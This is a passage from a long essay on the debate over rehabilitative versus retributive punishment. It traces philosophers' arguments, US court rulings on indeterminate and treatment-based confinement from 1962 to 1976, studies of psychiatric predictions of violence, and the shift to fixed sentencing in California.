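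Their confidence in the courts was partly justified, since judges later freed hundreds of men whom Patuxent's staff wanted to keep. But a judge deciding whether a man is still dangerous has little to go on except the experts' opinion. Judges control detention much better when they have a rule to enforce, such as a maximum term.

J. J. C. Smart, a philosopher in Adelaide, joined the dispute in 1954. He distinguished first-order questions, about how a rule applies to a case, from second-order questions, about whether to have the rule. A judge sentencing Daniel asks what the law prescribes for burglary. A legislator deciding what the law should prescribe has to ask only whether a measure will promote society's well-being. Smart thought that anyone who appealed to the Bible or to natural law to answer a second-order question was hiding his own dogmatism.

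Lewis replied later that year with a dilemma. If there is even one thing a community must not do, however happy it would make people, then we are judging usefulness by some other standard, and Smart has given up his position. If nothing is forbidden, then frame-ups and witch-hunts are acceptable whenever they are useful enough, which Lewis was sure Smart didn't believe.

Smart had a better defence than this allows. A legislator who cares only about well-being can still limit Daniel's sentence to two years without a theory of desert, because she knows how officials behave when nothing stops them. But she would have to raise that limit if the evidence showed that longer terms did more good, and Lewis wanted a limit that would hold whatever the evidence showed.

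In his reply to Morris and Buckle, Lewis conceded more than his original essay had suggested he would. He wanted society to be protected and wrote that he would be "very glad if all punishments were also cures". He asked only that the state first show that the offender deserved to lose his liberty, and then added "After that, as you please." Read literally, this makes desert only a condition for detaining someone. Daniel did burgle the shop, so the state could keep him until he was cured. Lewis can hardly have meant that, given his attack on indefinite sentences, so he must have wanted desert to limit the sentence as well as permit it. On that reading, he had no objection to treatment within a deserved sentence. His complaint that treatment is insulting applies when it replaces the judgement of guilt, and he wanted to keep adults from being "reduced to the level of the child, the pig, and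 the axe".

### What Allen saw in the institutions

Lewis started from a letter in a weekly magazine, whose author complained that prisons released offenders before curing them. Francis Allen, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had visited the places that were supposed to cure them. In *Criminal Justice, Legal Values and the Rehabilitative Ideal* (1959), he made three claims about the ideal's effects.

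Allen's first claim was that the rehabilitative ideal had narrowed what people studied. Criminologists examined the criminal so closely that they neglected the question of which acts should be crimes, although this determines who becomes eligible for treatment. They also neglected deterrence, which a leading textbook dismissed as a rationalisation of revenge. Allen found this strange, because the law's effect on the millions who never commit a serious crime may matter more than its effect on the hundreds of thousands who do.

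Allen's second claim was that practice had debased the ideal, partly because the language of therapy hid what was happening. He described visiting an institution for disturbed children that the state legislature had founded with high hopes. Before the tour, the supervising psychiatrist spoke for an hour, fifty minutes of it about problems of custody. The building had a cell for solitary confinement, which Allen recalled the staff calling the "quiet room". At another institution, a boy had to stand facing a wall while someone sprayed his back with a fire hose, and this was called "hydrotherapy". Such labels can mislead the staff as well as the public. A psychiatrist who prescribes the quiet room may not notice that solitary confinement needs to be justified.

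The rehabilitative ideal had also made the law harsher, despite its reputation for leniency. Juvenile courts could punish children for conduct that the law would ignore in an adult. Proposals for wholly indeterminate sentences tended toward longer imprisonment, and civil commitment laws allowed people to be confined indefinitely with fewer protections than in a criminal trial. Allen concluded that measures introduced as therapy tended to become ways of keeping people locked up.

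He gave examples to support this but didn't count cases. Babbage cites a figure from California that is consistent with his claim. The journalist Jessica Mitford reported that the median time served there before a first release rose from twenty to thirty-six months over the two decades after the state introduced group therapy and similar programmes. That was twice the national average. This doesn't prove that therapy lengthened the terms, because California may also have been imprisoning people for more serious crimes.

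Allen's third claim was that the ideal conflicted with individual liberty. He saw the problem as regulating the power of "men of good will" who regard their training and motives as enough protection. One danger was that they could claim knowledge nobody had. "Sexual psychopath" laws let states confine people indefinitely for being potentially dangerous. Allen asked whether anyone could identify such people reliably, whether anyone knew how to cure them, and whether the institutions had the staff to try. He cited several competent observers who had answered no to all three questions.

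Good intentions also made courts careless about procedure. Some judges received a psychiatric report on the defendant before deciding whether he was guilty. In Michigan, a hospital transferred a man to the state prison because he wouldn't admit the sexual deviation for which a court had committed him. A state psychiatrist defended the transfer by saying the man was resisting therapy. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered his release in 1958 because no court had ever tried him for an offence.

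Allen's most telling case was a man in his eighties whom a state had held for about thirty years. He had killed his wife, apparently while drunk, and a court had acquitted him as insane, though the staff generally agreed that he had probably never been psychotic. His elderly sister was willing to take him in. The director gave Allen two reasons for keeping him. The first was that the law required a finding that the man was no longer dangerous, and he might kill again. The second was that he was "better off here". The place was called a hospital but was really a prison, and it provided nothing that deserved the name of therapy. Allen replied to the first reason that the director couldn't be certain that he wouldn't kill someone himself. The second reason shows what worried Lewis, because the director offered it sincerely and no fact about the man's life inside seemed to count against it.

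Allen credited rehabilitation with making criminal justice more decent, and he wanted to keep it. But he wanted officials to treat any substantial, involuntary loss of liberty as punishment, whatever its motive, and to decide whether a person had committed the act before discussing what treatment he needed. A maximum term would deal with Allen's complaint about severity and would have sent the old man home, but it would not have protected the boy under the fire hose, who needed a limit on what staff could do to him on any given day.

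### Menninger's case against punishment

In *The Crime of Punishment*, a popular defence of treatment, the psychiatrist Karl Menninger (1968) argued that punishing criminals fails to protect society and makes crime worse, so its cruelty serves no purpose. If he was right, people who believe offenders deserve punishment have to explain why the state should inflict it when this leaves everyone less safe. Lewis said very little about what prisons do to the people in them.

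Hallinan's *Crime, Punishment, and Psychiatry* (1969) lists the reforms Menninger proposed. Trials would establish only the facts of the crime. Specialists would then decide when to release each prisoner, based on how he responded to treatment. Menninger also wanted diagnostic centres and much more help for prisoners before and after release. His book also supported automatic penalties fixed in advance, which Hallinan found inconsistent.

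In *The Crime of Punishment*, Menninger wrote that the word justice "irritates scientists", a remark quoted by Szasz, his fellow psychiatrist and critic. Menninger argued that nobody asks a surgeon whether a cancer operation is just, and that it is absurd to ask this about how to deal with a compulsive shoplifter. Lewis had imagined experts saying almost the same thing nineteen years earlier. The comparison fails because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. If a surgeon operated on a competent adult who had refused, people would ask whether it was just.

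In his review *Criminal Punishment and Psychiatric Fallacies*, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy considered Menninger's views typical of psychiatrists and social scientists, and politically dangerous. If prisons are as harmful as claimed, that is a reason to send fewer people there for less time, not to impose an indeterminate sentence that might keep Daniel in the same kind of building for fifteen years.

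### A right to be punished

The American philosopher Herbert Morris (not the Melbourne criminologist) published the most ambitious argument against replacing punishment with therapy in *Persons and Punishment* (1968), which compares two ways of running a society. According to *The Right to Punishment*, a set of Pomona College class notes on the paper, the first system starts from the idea that everyone benefits from the law and carries the burden of obeying it. By taking the benefit without the burden, a criminal gets more freedom than other people allow themselves, and punishment restores the balance.

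The therapy system treats crime as the product of causes people have little control over, and it aims to prevent harm. A person's choices therefore matter little, and there is no strong reason to wait until he has done something wrong before treating him. Herbert Morris argued that everyone has a right to be treated as a person, that this means respecting his choices, and that only the punishment system does so. He concluded that people have a right to be punished, which they can't give up.

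The difficulty is that people can usually waive their rights, and most offenders would gladly waive this one. The Pomona notes suggest a more modest version, in which a person who commits a crime gives society permission to punish him, and society may choose not to. They also question whether respecting choices is the only way to treat someone as a person. A baby or a patient in a coma is a person too, and caring for one isn't disrespectful, but Daniel, unlike them, is able to refuse.

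Setting a maximum term for treatment doesn't meet Herbert Morris's objection. If the state makes Daniel undergo therapy because it regards his burglary as a symptom, it ignores his choices whether the therapy lasts two years or fifteen. But Morris's argument is no reason to refuse Daniel an alcohol programme that he wants. The thesis *Retribution Requires Rehabilitation* goes further and argues that Morris's own premises demand such programmes. Morris holds that punishment is supposed to restore law-abiding people's confidence that others will obey the law, and the thesis argues that punishment alone has never restored it.

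In 1981 he proposed what he called a paternalistic theory of punishment, in which the state punishes wrongdoers for their own moral good. The theory resembles the view he had attacked, except that it models the state on a parent rather than a doctor. According to Pomona College's notes on the later paper, he looked at how punishment works in a child's development and argued that adult punishment should follow the same pattern. The offender should come to feel guilt, repair his relationships and recover as a morally autonomous person. A drug that stopped Daniel from stealing would not achieve this, because it would not teach him why stealing was wrong.

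The theory has trouble with people who can't feel guilt. Herbert Morris suggested that punishing them has no moral justification, which leaves it unclear what society may do to protect itself from them. Another objection in the notes is that an apology and repayment might repair a relationship better than a prison term. And a state that waits for guilt before it releases someone is again looking for remorse, as California's parole board did, so the theory is safer if the punishment ends on a fixed date whether or not the lesson has worked.

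### Penalties that benefit the offender

Birks (2020), in *Paternalism as Punishment*, also defends paternalism towards offenders, but more narrowly. Herbert Morris's later theory addressed why the state should punish, while Birks leaves that question open and addresses only how. If a vandal deserves a certain amount of hardship, for example, a court could impose it by denying him cigarettes. It could make a tax fraudster exercise or read good literature. Each penalty is unpleasant for a while, which satisfies people who want the offender to suffer or want to deter others, but it leaves him better off in the end.

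Birks sees three advantages of treatment over ordinary punishment. It does less harm overall. Courts will always convict some innocent people, and they would at least gain something from treatment. It might also cost less than prison, which cost more than £40,000 a year per inmate in the UK.

The main objection is that it is wrong to run a competent adult's life for him. Birks replies that if this is wrong because it overrides his choices, prison overrides far more of them than a reading course does. If it is wrong because it insults him by assuming he can't look after himself, some penalties don't make that assumption. A court can make someone read novels without thinking that his life was going badly before, just as a man who plays cricket isn't making a mistake by never riding a horse. Birks concedes that banning cigarettes for the sake of someone's health usually is insulting in this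 way.

Birks's proposal avoids most of what Lewis attacked, because it applies only to offenders and forbids the state to harm them further once a penalty has served its purpose. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the benefit is real. Birks says he doesn't defend penalties that are meant to help but fail, yet Brockway also believed that his strap was good for the men he beat. One of Birks's examples is forcible chemical castration for sexual offences. He counts the side effects towards making the punishment severe enough, and treats the loss of the desire to offend as the benefit.

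The proposal would also require a lot of discretion. A smoker who already wants to quit would hardly mind a ban on cigarettes, so Birks would give him a different penalty that conflicts with his plans. Officials would have to find out what each offender cares about in order to interfere with it.

### Norval Morris's compromise

By 1974 Norval Morris had come to accept part of Lewis's position. In *The Future of Imprisonment* he argued that no sentence should exceed what the offender deserves for the crimes before the court, and that within that limit judges should choose the least severe sentence that achieves its purpose. On this view, which scholars call limiting retributivism, desert rules out sentences that are clearly too harsh but doesn't determine a single correct one.

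Prisons would offer more treatment than before, but no judge would send anyone to prison to receive it, and nobody's release would depend on taking part. Daniel would learn his release date early in his sentence. This would meet both Herbert Morris's demand for respect and Lewis's demand for a limit. It would also remove most of the pressure that makes consent in prison doubtful, because neither refusing treatment nor pretending would change Daniel's release date.

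The compromise depends on someone being able to say what a crime deserves. Weinreb, a legal scholar, notes that people who believe in desert have found it hard to turn the idea into an amount of punishment. A range is easier to defend than an exact figure, but a legislature that thinks burglars deserve up to fifteen years can respect Norval Morris's limit and still keep Daniel for fifteen years. In response to this problem, Andrew von Hirsch's *Doing Justice* (1976) proposed tying sentences more closely to the seriousness of the crime, which would leave judges less room for mercy.

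If Rappeport of Patuxent was right that the men who most need therapy don't seek it, voluntary programmes will fill up with people who would have done fairly well anyway. Outcome studies would have to show whether compelled treatment does any better.

The hardest cases are people who are still dangerous when their deserved term ends. Norval Morris would have released them because he thought predictions of violence were wrong too often to justify holding anyone longer than they deserved. Breeding, the Maryland thief who strangled a young woman after a jury declined to commit him, would also have gone free under this rule. In the 1950s, Morris and Buckle had criticised Lewis for overlooking victims like her.

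## Courts restore procedural protections, 1962–1976

Lewis and Allen were arguing about what the law should be, but a lawyer with a client in Patuxent had to work with the law as it stood. Around 1960, it rested on the argument that treatment isn't punishment. Most of the Constitution's strongest safeguards, such as a jury and proof beyond reasonable doubt, belong to criminal prosecutions, which can end in punishment. Under this argument, a hearing that could lead only to treatment was civil, and the state didn't owe the person those safeguards, however long the treatment lasted.

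People confined for treatment still need procedural safeguards, even though treatment often isn't punishment, at least if punishment has to express condemnation. Cross-examination helps stop the state from locking up the wrong person, and that risk is the same whatever officials hope to do for him once he is inside.

In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made being addicted to narcotics a crime punishable by at least ninety days in jail, reasoning that addiction is an illness. But the majority added that a state could confine addicts for compulsory treatment. It set no limit on the length, so an addict who successfully challenged a jail sentence could still be held for longer in a locked hospital.

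### Gerald Gault's telephone call

In June 1964 a woman in Gila County, Arizona, complained of a lewd telephone call. The sheriff took her neighbour Gerald Gault, aged fifteen, into custody while his parents were at work, and left no message for them. The US Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967) describes what followed. A probation officer filed a petition that called Gerald "a delinquent minor" without giving any facts, and never showed it to the family. Gerald's mother asked for the complainant to attend and say which of two boys had done the talking. The judge said the complainant didn't have to attend, and he never spoke to her. Nobody made a transcript, and two months later the participants disagreed about what Gerald had admitted. The judge had also kept in mind an old accusation that Gerald had stolen a baseball glove, although no court had heard it.

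He committed Gerald to the State Industrial School for up to six years, until the boy turned twenty-one or officials discharged him. An adult who used the same language faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail. Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases.

Juvenile courts had their own version of the civil label. Their founders wanted judges to ask how a child had become what he was and what would help him, rather than whether he was guilty. Lawyers then justified this with the theory that a child has a right "not to liberty but to custody". Under this theory, if his parents fail to control him, the state gives him the custody he was owed and takes nothing away. Children in these courts often had fewer rights than someone sued over a debt, who would at least learn in advance what the case was about.

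Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the Court, looked instead at where Gerald would live. In an industrial school, guards and a strict routine replace a boy's family, and Fortas thought the school's name made no constitutional difference. The Court held that a child who could be sent to such a place must get written notice of the specific charges in time to prepare, and a lawyer, at public expense if necessary. The child may also refuse to incriminate himself and, unless he has validly confessed, may cross-examine sworn witnesses.

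Defenders of the old system said that informality helped children, because a fatherly judge could reach a boy whom a trial would only frighten. In reply, Fortas cited the sociologists Wheeler and Cottrell, who had found that a child may feel tricked if stern discipline follows a friendly chat, and may then resist efforts to reform him. He added that in Washington, D.C., about 66% of the sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds whom police referred to the juvenile court had been there before. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that informality caused reoffending. But Fortas only had to answer the claim that the benefits of informality made up for the lost rights, and nobody had measured those benefits.

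*Gault* covers only the hearing that decides whether a child is delinquent. The Court did not address what police do before the hearing or how a judge decides what to do with the child afterwards. It also declined to rule on whether children have a right to a transcript or an appeal. An Arizona judge who followed the new rules and found that Gerald had made the telephone call could still have confined him for six years.

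### One conviction, two sentences

Five weeks before *Gault*, the Court had considered a similar problem in an adult's case. Colorado had convicted a man named Specht of taking indecent liberties, which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. The judge instead sentenced him under the state's Sex Offenders Act to a term of between one day and life. The Act allowed this if the judge thought Specht would be a threat of bodily harm to the public, or was a habitual offender and mentally ill. Psychiatrists examined Specht and sent the judge a report, but he had no hearing at which to question them or offer his own evidence.

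In *Specht v. Patterson* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not give Francis Specht a longer sentence for being dangerous without a hearing, a lawyer, the chance to cross-examine witnesses, and findings clear enough for an appeal court to review. Being dangerous wasn't part of the crime for which he had been convicted, so it was a new accusation and needed its own hearing. These protections applied whether a state called the proceeding civil or criminal. The Court also classed the longer sentence as criminal punishment, although it was meant to prevent future harm.

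*Specht* left in place *Williams v. New York* (1949), in which the Court had let a judge choose between life imprisonment and death partly on the basis of reports that the defendant couldn't test in court. Together, the two cases mean that a state must give a person a hearing when it raises his maximum sentence, but not when it uses a wide range that the conviction already allows. Daniel, the invented burglar, could get fifteen years on his conviction alone, so *Specht* gives him no right to question the psychologist who wrote that he plays down his offence.

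A legislature can therefore avoid *Specht* by setting a long enough original maximum. Wimberly, a prisoner, argued that he was owed a new hearing because he had served twenty-four years of an indeterminate term. The Tenth Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, rejected his argument because he had not yet served his maximum, which was life.

A New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of assault in 1959 and sentenced him to at most three years. In 1961 officials moved him to Dannemora, a hospital that the prison department ran for mentally ill convicts, and they kept him there after his sentence expired that December. State psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital.

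In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that New York had denied Baxstrom, a prisoner whose sentence was ending, the equal protection of the laws in two ways. The state denied him the jury review available to everyone else facing civil commitment. It also held him in a prison-run hospital without a court finding that he was dangerously mentally ill, which it required for everyone except people whose sentences were ending. The Court objected to the difference in treatment, which is a weaker ground than due process because New York could have complied by taking jury review away from everybody.

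Baxstrom moved to a civil hospital, where a jury decided he didn't need to stay. He went home in May 1966 and died a few weeks later during epileptic seizures.

### What the Baxstrom patients did next

The ruling also applied to hundreds of other people, and New York moved 967 of them from its two high-security hospitals to eighteen ordinary ones, where staff were afraid of them. The ruling forced the state to move patients whom its psychiatrists had wanted to keep in high security, so it tested the psychiatrists' judgment in a way that Patuxent never had.

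In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973), the sociologist Henry Steadman reported what happened over the next four years. He and his colleagues collected hospital and police records for the whole group and studied a sample of 246 people in detail, made up of a random fifth of the men and all 47 women. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a high-security hospital. In the sample, 20% had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. Hospitals released 121 of the 246 at some time, for an average of about two and a half years each. Police arrested 21 of them. Courts convicted nine, and only three of the convictions were for felonies.

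Half of the patients were still in civil hospitals in October 1970, so they had little chance to commit crimes outside. The assault figure includes assaults on the wards, however, so confinement doesn't account for it. The patients' age matters more. They were forty-seven on average when they moved, after an average of fourteen years in high-security hospitals. Steadman warned that they didn't represent the much younger people whom courts were then sending to those hospitals.

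He also compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two preceding years. Of the approved patients, 6% had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Among those released, police rearrested 12% of the approved patients and 17% of the Baxstrom patients. The psychiatrists may therefore have had some ability to identify safer patients. But the approved men were also ten years older on average, so selecting patients by age alone might have produced similar results.

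The researchers then looked for a better rule. The best one they found picked out patients under fifty with a fairly serious criminal record. They tested it on 98 released patients from the sample, fourteen of whom had behaved violently.

| | Violent after release | Not violent |
|---|---|---|
| Under fifty with a more serious record | 11 | 25 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 59 |

Keeping the 36 people in the top row locked up would have stopped eleven of the fourteen violent patients, but it would also have confined twenty-five who were not violent. Counting the three violent patients it missed, the rule makes twenty-eight mistakes, while predicting that nobody would be violent makes only fourteen. These figures overstate the rule's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing who had been violent. A state might still prefer the rule if it thinks one assault is worse than wrongly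 confining two people, but it should state that judgment openly.

In June 1976 the psychiatrist Abraham Halpern attacked the research in a review of *Careers of the Criminally Insane*, the book Steadman and Joseph Cocozza wrote about it. Some of his objections appear in their reply, *Comments on the Review by Abraham L. Halpern, M.D.* (Steadman and Cocozza, 1976). Halpern thought they had counted people who weren't true Baxstrom patients and shouldn't have combined patients from two different hospitals. They answered that the state had decided whom the ruling covered, and that they had combined the two groups only after finding no significant differences in how they behaved.

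Halpern's more serious objection was that the hospitals had kept these people because they were mentally ill, regardless of whether they were dangerous. If so, nobody had made a prediction for their good behaviour to refute. Steadman and Cocozza pointed to a footnote in the *Baxstrom* opinion, where the state's lawyer had suggested that keeping someone in Dannemora required evidence of current danger. That is evidence of the official procedure, but it doesn't show what a psychiatrist thought about each of the 967 patients, and Steadman himself had called the predictions "implicit". The study is good evidence that the state was holding far more people in high security than it needed to, but weaker evidence about how well an individual psychiatrist can predict violence.

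Cocozza and Steadman's next study largely avoided this problem because it used psychiatrists' explicit predictions. They followed defendants unfit to stand trial on felony charges, whom two court-appointed psychiatrists had classed as dangerous or not. Over three years, police arrested 14% of the released "dangerous" group for a violent crime and 16% of the others, as Steadman reports in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*. With only 166 people released, the study could have missed a small difference between the groups, but a court that adds years to someone's confinement because of a psychiatrist's prediction is assuming a large one.

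### Patuxent in the courts

In 1964 a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's defective delinquent law on its face in *Sas v. Maryland*, a case brought by five Patuxent inmates. The judges noted that the law gave the accused more procedural safeguards than any similar law that courts had upheld. Patuxent's inmates did already have the lawyer, the hearing and the independent psychiatrist that Specht lacked.

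But they also sent the case back for an inquiry into how the law worked in practice. They asked whether Patuxent pursued its therapeutic aims well enough to justify calling the procedure civil, or whether it had become a device for "warehousing the obnoxious and antisocial elements of society". This was better than accepting or ignoring the label, because it required the state to justify the label by providing treatment.

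The state courts investigated first, in the case of Samuel Daniels, a real man unconnected to the invented Daniel. He pleaded guilty to larceny in 1958 and was sentenced to at most three years. Juries found him to be a defective delinquent in 1959 and again in 1964. After eight days of testimony from witnesses including Karl Menninger, the trial judges decided that Patuxent provided effective treatment and that the civil label was justified. Maryland's highest court agreed in *Director of Patuxent Institution v. Daniels* (1966).

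A day or two before the trial judges were due to file their opinion, someone discovered a mistake in the court's records. The records listed Daniels's crime as storehouse breaking and larceny, but he had admitted only petty larceny, which wasn't serious enough for a referral to Patuxent. Apparently nobody had checked his conviction before then, even though he had had lawyers and two jury hearings. The state opposed his release, arguing among other things that petty larceny was a crime of violence, but the judges ordered him released, more than six years after the first jury's finding.

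In *Sas v. State of Maryland* (1969), two years after *Gault* and *Specht*, the federal trial court then accepted the state courts' findings and upheld the law as applied. The appeals court affirmed in 1971, although it disliked the low standard of proof.

Edward McNeil's case was easier, because no court had found him to be a defective delinquent. Patuxent had held him past the end of his sentence because he refused, at least fifteen times, to cooperate with its examiners. Maryland offered three justifications, and the US Supreme Court rejected them all in *McNeil v. Director, Patuxent Institution* (1972). Maryland first argued that he was there only for observation, and that observation needs few safeguards. The Court rejected this because he had been held for six years with no end in sight, which was too long to count as a brief observation.

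Maryland also compared McNeil to a witness jailed for contempt until he agrees to talk. The Court answered that even contempt requires a hearing, where a judge could ask whether McNeil's silence was deliberate or a symptom of mental illness. The state's last argument was that he was probably a defective delinquent, because most people who refuse to cooperate are. The Court replied that if the staff could diagnose him from his silence, they could have reported to the sentencing court years earlier.

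The Court ordered his release but didn't decide whether he had a constitutional right to refuse the examination. Justice William O. Douglas would have held that he did. On the same day, the Court dismissed the wider challenge to Patuxent that grew out of *Sas*. One of the four men had since been freed, and the other three were serving criminal sentences that would have kept them in custody even if they had won. Douglas dissented, objecting that Maryland could lock someone up indefinitely on the standard of proof used in car accident lawsuits. The Court never ruled on the Maryland law, and states could still classify such confinement as civil, as Kansas did in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997).

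### What staff may do in the name of treatment

A fair hearing about whether to confine someone does not protect him from what happens on the ward. Staff at the Iowa Security Medical Facility practised what they called aversion therapy by injecting inmates with apomorphine, a drug that made them vomit for fifteen minutes to an hour. They gave the injections for offences such as swearing, lying or failing to get up, sometimes on the word of another inmate.

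In *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), a federal appeals court held that aversion therapy by injection was cruel and unusual punishment unless the inmate had agreed to it. He had to consent in writing after learning the risks, and he could withdraw consent at any time by telling a member of staff. A doctor had to authorise each injection, and a professional had to have personally seen the misbehaviour. The right to withdraw was probably the most important protection, because an inmate who consents in a calm moment only finds out what the therapy is like during the first injection. Under this rule, Brockway couldn't have defended his use of the strap at Elmira merely by calling it treatment.

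A Michigan trial court went further in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (1973). The state had held a man for about seventeen years under a sexual psychopath law, and researchers wanted to test whether brain surgery would reduce his aggression. He signed a consent form, his parents agreed, and two review committees approved. The court ruled that someone in his position couldn't validly consent to experimental brain surgery. The procedure was risky and irreversible, nobody knew enough about its effects to inform him properly, and a man whose release depends on pleasing his doctors isn't free to refuse them. He changed his mind about the operation after the court had separately found his detention unlawful.

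The judges based their ruling on the danger and uncertainty of the operation, and accepted that patients in locked hospitals could consent to established treatments. If confinement alone had made consent invalid, these patients could not even have agreed to have a tooth out. The compromise is sensible, but it does not address most of the pressures found in prisons. The ruling also came from a single trial court, so it didn't bind judges elsewhere.

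*Clonce v. Richardson* (1974) concerned START, a behaviour modification programme that federal officials ran at a prison hospital in Missouri. They picked prisoners they considered disruptive and transferred them without asking them. New arrivals lost most of their privileges and earned them back by moving up through levels, much as at Elmira and Patuxent. Officials had closed the programme by the time the judge ruled, so he didn't decide whether it was lawful. But he held that prisoners should have had a hearing before their transfer, even though officials described START as treatment.

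Two years later the Supreme Court weakened this protection. In *Meachum v. Fano* (1976), it held that the Constitution doesn't normally entitle a convicted prisoner to a hearing before the state moves him to a harsher prison. Prisoners who wanted to stay out of such programmes now had to show that being placed in one differed from an ordinary transfer.

### When the maximum is too long

In *In re Lynch* (1972), the California Supreme Court limited how long a sentence could be even when the state had imposed it by the correct procedure. None of the rulings described above did that. John Lynch had exposed himself in his car at a drive-in restaurant after an earlier conviction for indecent exposure. A first offence carried at most six months in jail, but a second carried one year to life. He had been in prison for more than five years.

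The court held that judges must assess an indeterminate sentence by its maximum, because the prisoner has no right to anything shorter. It therefore refused to assume that the Adult Authority would release Lynch when he was ready. It then considered how much danger the offence posed, how California punished more serious crimes, and how other states punished the same one. Lynch had hurt nobody. Manslaughter in California carried at most fifteen years, and most other states treated even repeated indecent exposure as a minor crime. The court concluded that a life maximum was so disproportionate that it violated the state constitution.

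This removed one of the main attractions of the indeterminate sentence for legislators, who could set a very long maximum and trust the board to choose a reasonable term. But the ruling relied on California's constitution, applied only to extreme cases, and didn't help a prisoner whose maximum was acceptable but whom the board held too long. In *In re Rodriguez* (1975), which concerned a man who had served twenty-two years for molesting a child, the same court told the Adult Authority to fix each prisoner's maximum promptly and in proportion to his offense.

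### Another year for Daniel

By the mid-1970s courts agreed that many kinds of official decision required some procedure, but they had no general method for deciding how much. The Supreme Court provided one in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. Judges should weigh three things:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
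3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. He could respond in writing before the payments stopped and have a full hearing afterwards, and he would get the money back if he won.

Suppose a new law gives Daniel a release date after three years but lets a treatment board postpone it by a year if he still needs treatment. The board reads his file in private, including the psychologist's remark about his lack of insight and a report of a second fight in the canteen. It then tells him by letter that he will stay.

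Daniel's interest is far stronger than Eldridge's, because nobody can give him back a year. The law has set his release date, and the board is taking it away. If the board were instead deciding whether to do him a favour, the state would have a good argument that a convicted burglar has only a hope of early release.

How much a hearing reduces the risk of error depends on the kind of error. If the fight involved another prisoner with the same surname, Daniel could prove it once he had seen the report and called a witness. But if the report is accurate and the board has misjudged how he will behave outside, a hearing will help much less, since the psychiatrists in Cocozza and Steadman's second study did no better than chance. Board members may also defer to the expert. In Steadman's research on defendants' fitness for trial, judges followed the psychiatrists about 90% of the time. But Steadman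 also cited a study of civil commitment hearings in which courts committed significantly fewer people when a lawyer was present.

The cost is easier to estimate. Suppose the board postpones a hundred releases a year, each hearing costs $1,000, and the hearings reveal that ten postponements were based on false facts. The state then pays $100,000 to prevent ten wrongful years in prison, or $10,000 for each. Patuxent spent close to that much on an inmate in a year, so the state would recover some of the money by not keeping those ten men. If the hearings revealed only one mistake, preventing that wrongful year would cost $100,000, and the test gives a judge no way to decide whether a year of someone's life is worth that much.

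The state also has to consider that psychologists may write less frankly if prisoners can read their reports, and that a hearing may lead to the release of someone dangerous, as when a Maryland jury freed Breeding. These are reasons to withhold an informant's name or to let the board hear the psychologist's side in full, but they don't justify keeping the accusation secret. A court applying the test should probably give Daniel written notice, access to the file, a chance to appear with witnesses, a panel that doesn't include the people treating him, and written reasons. His rights to a lawyer and to examine how a risk score is computed are less certain. Wisconsin's highest court considered the risk score issue in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

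Daniel could still lose. If the fight happened and he does need more treatment, the *Mathews* test can't help him any further, and he has to argue, as Lynch did, that the sentence is too long for the crime.

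## Fixed sentences and the return of indefinite detention, 1971–2026

By 1976 courts had made Daniel more likely to get a hearing, but a parole board could still keep him for fifteen years over $400. Legislatures removed that power because two political camps that agreed on little else had both turned against the indeterminate sentence.

The attack from the left came in *Struggle for Justice* (1971), a report by a working party of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. Quakers had helped to create the penitentiary in Philadelphia in the 1790s, and the working party, which included former prisoners, now rejected it. They objected mainly to discretion. Under the treatment model, officials were supposed to fit every decision to the individual, so they could be harsher on black, poor or rebellious people at each stage from arrest to parole without having to say why. The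 working party wanted short sentences fixed by law, the same for everyone who committed the same act, and treatment only for people who asked for it.

*Doing Justice* (1976), which Andrew von Hirsch wrote for a committee chaired by a former Republican senator, set out how fixed sentences might work. Each crime would have a standard penalty based on the harm it did and how far the offender was to blame, and judges could go slightly above or below it. Few prison terms would exceed three years, and none would exceed five except for some murders. In their introduction, Willard Gaylin and David Rothman described the book's aim as "to do as little mischief as possible".

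Conservatives complained that parole boards let dangerous men out early and that a sentence of unknown length couldn't deter anyone. In *Thinking About Crime* (1975), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that prisons couldn't be relied on to reform anyone but could at least keep offenders off the streets. Critics on the left and right both cited Robert Martinson's 1974 review of treatment studies, which many took as proof that no treatment worked.

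There was wide agreement that a parole board shouldn't choose the release date, but not on how long prisoners should serve. Von Hirsch expected fixed terms to be short, while many of his allies expected them to be long.

### California's fixed terms

Governor Jerry Brown signed California's Uniform Determinate Sentencing Act in 1976, and it took effect in July 1977. The act declared that "the purpose of imprisonment for crime is punishment". For most felonies the judge now chose one of three terms, normally the middle one. Daniel's shop burglary would have brought sixteen months, two years or three years, less time off for good behaviour. The Adult Authority kept its power over only a minority of prisoners, such as murderers serving life.

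The legal scholar Franklin Zimring had warned that a legislator could turn a one-year term into a six-year term with a pencil and an eraser. California's legislators soon began lengthening terms, and in 1978 they raised the three terms for rape from three, four and five years to three, six and eight. In 1982 voters approved an extra five years for each earlier serious felony. The "three strikes" law of 1994 required twenty-five years to life for any third felony if the first two were serious or violent, and burgling a house counted as serious. If Daniel had burgled two houses when he was younger, the shop burglary could have kept him in prison for at least twenty-five years under this law.

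Politicians had an incentive to keep lengthening sentences. A legislator who votes for a longer term gets credit within the week, but the prison population doesn't grow until years later, when people who would have been released are still in prison. A parole board, for all its faults, has to deal with crowding as it happens.

The discretion that the reformers had tried to abolish also reappeared in the choice of charge. Under the old law the exact charge mattered less, because the board could consider what a man had done. Once each charge had its own sentence, the charge largely determined the punishment. Albert Alschuler, a law professor, predicted in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power* (1978) that fixed terms would therefore strengthen prosecutors, who make their decisions in private negotiations and rarely have to explain them.

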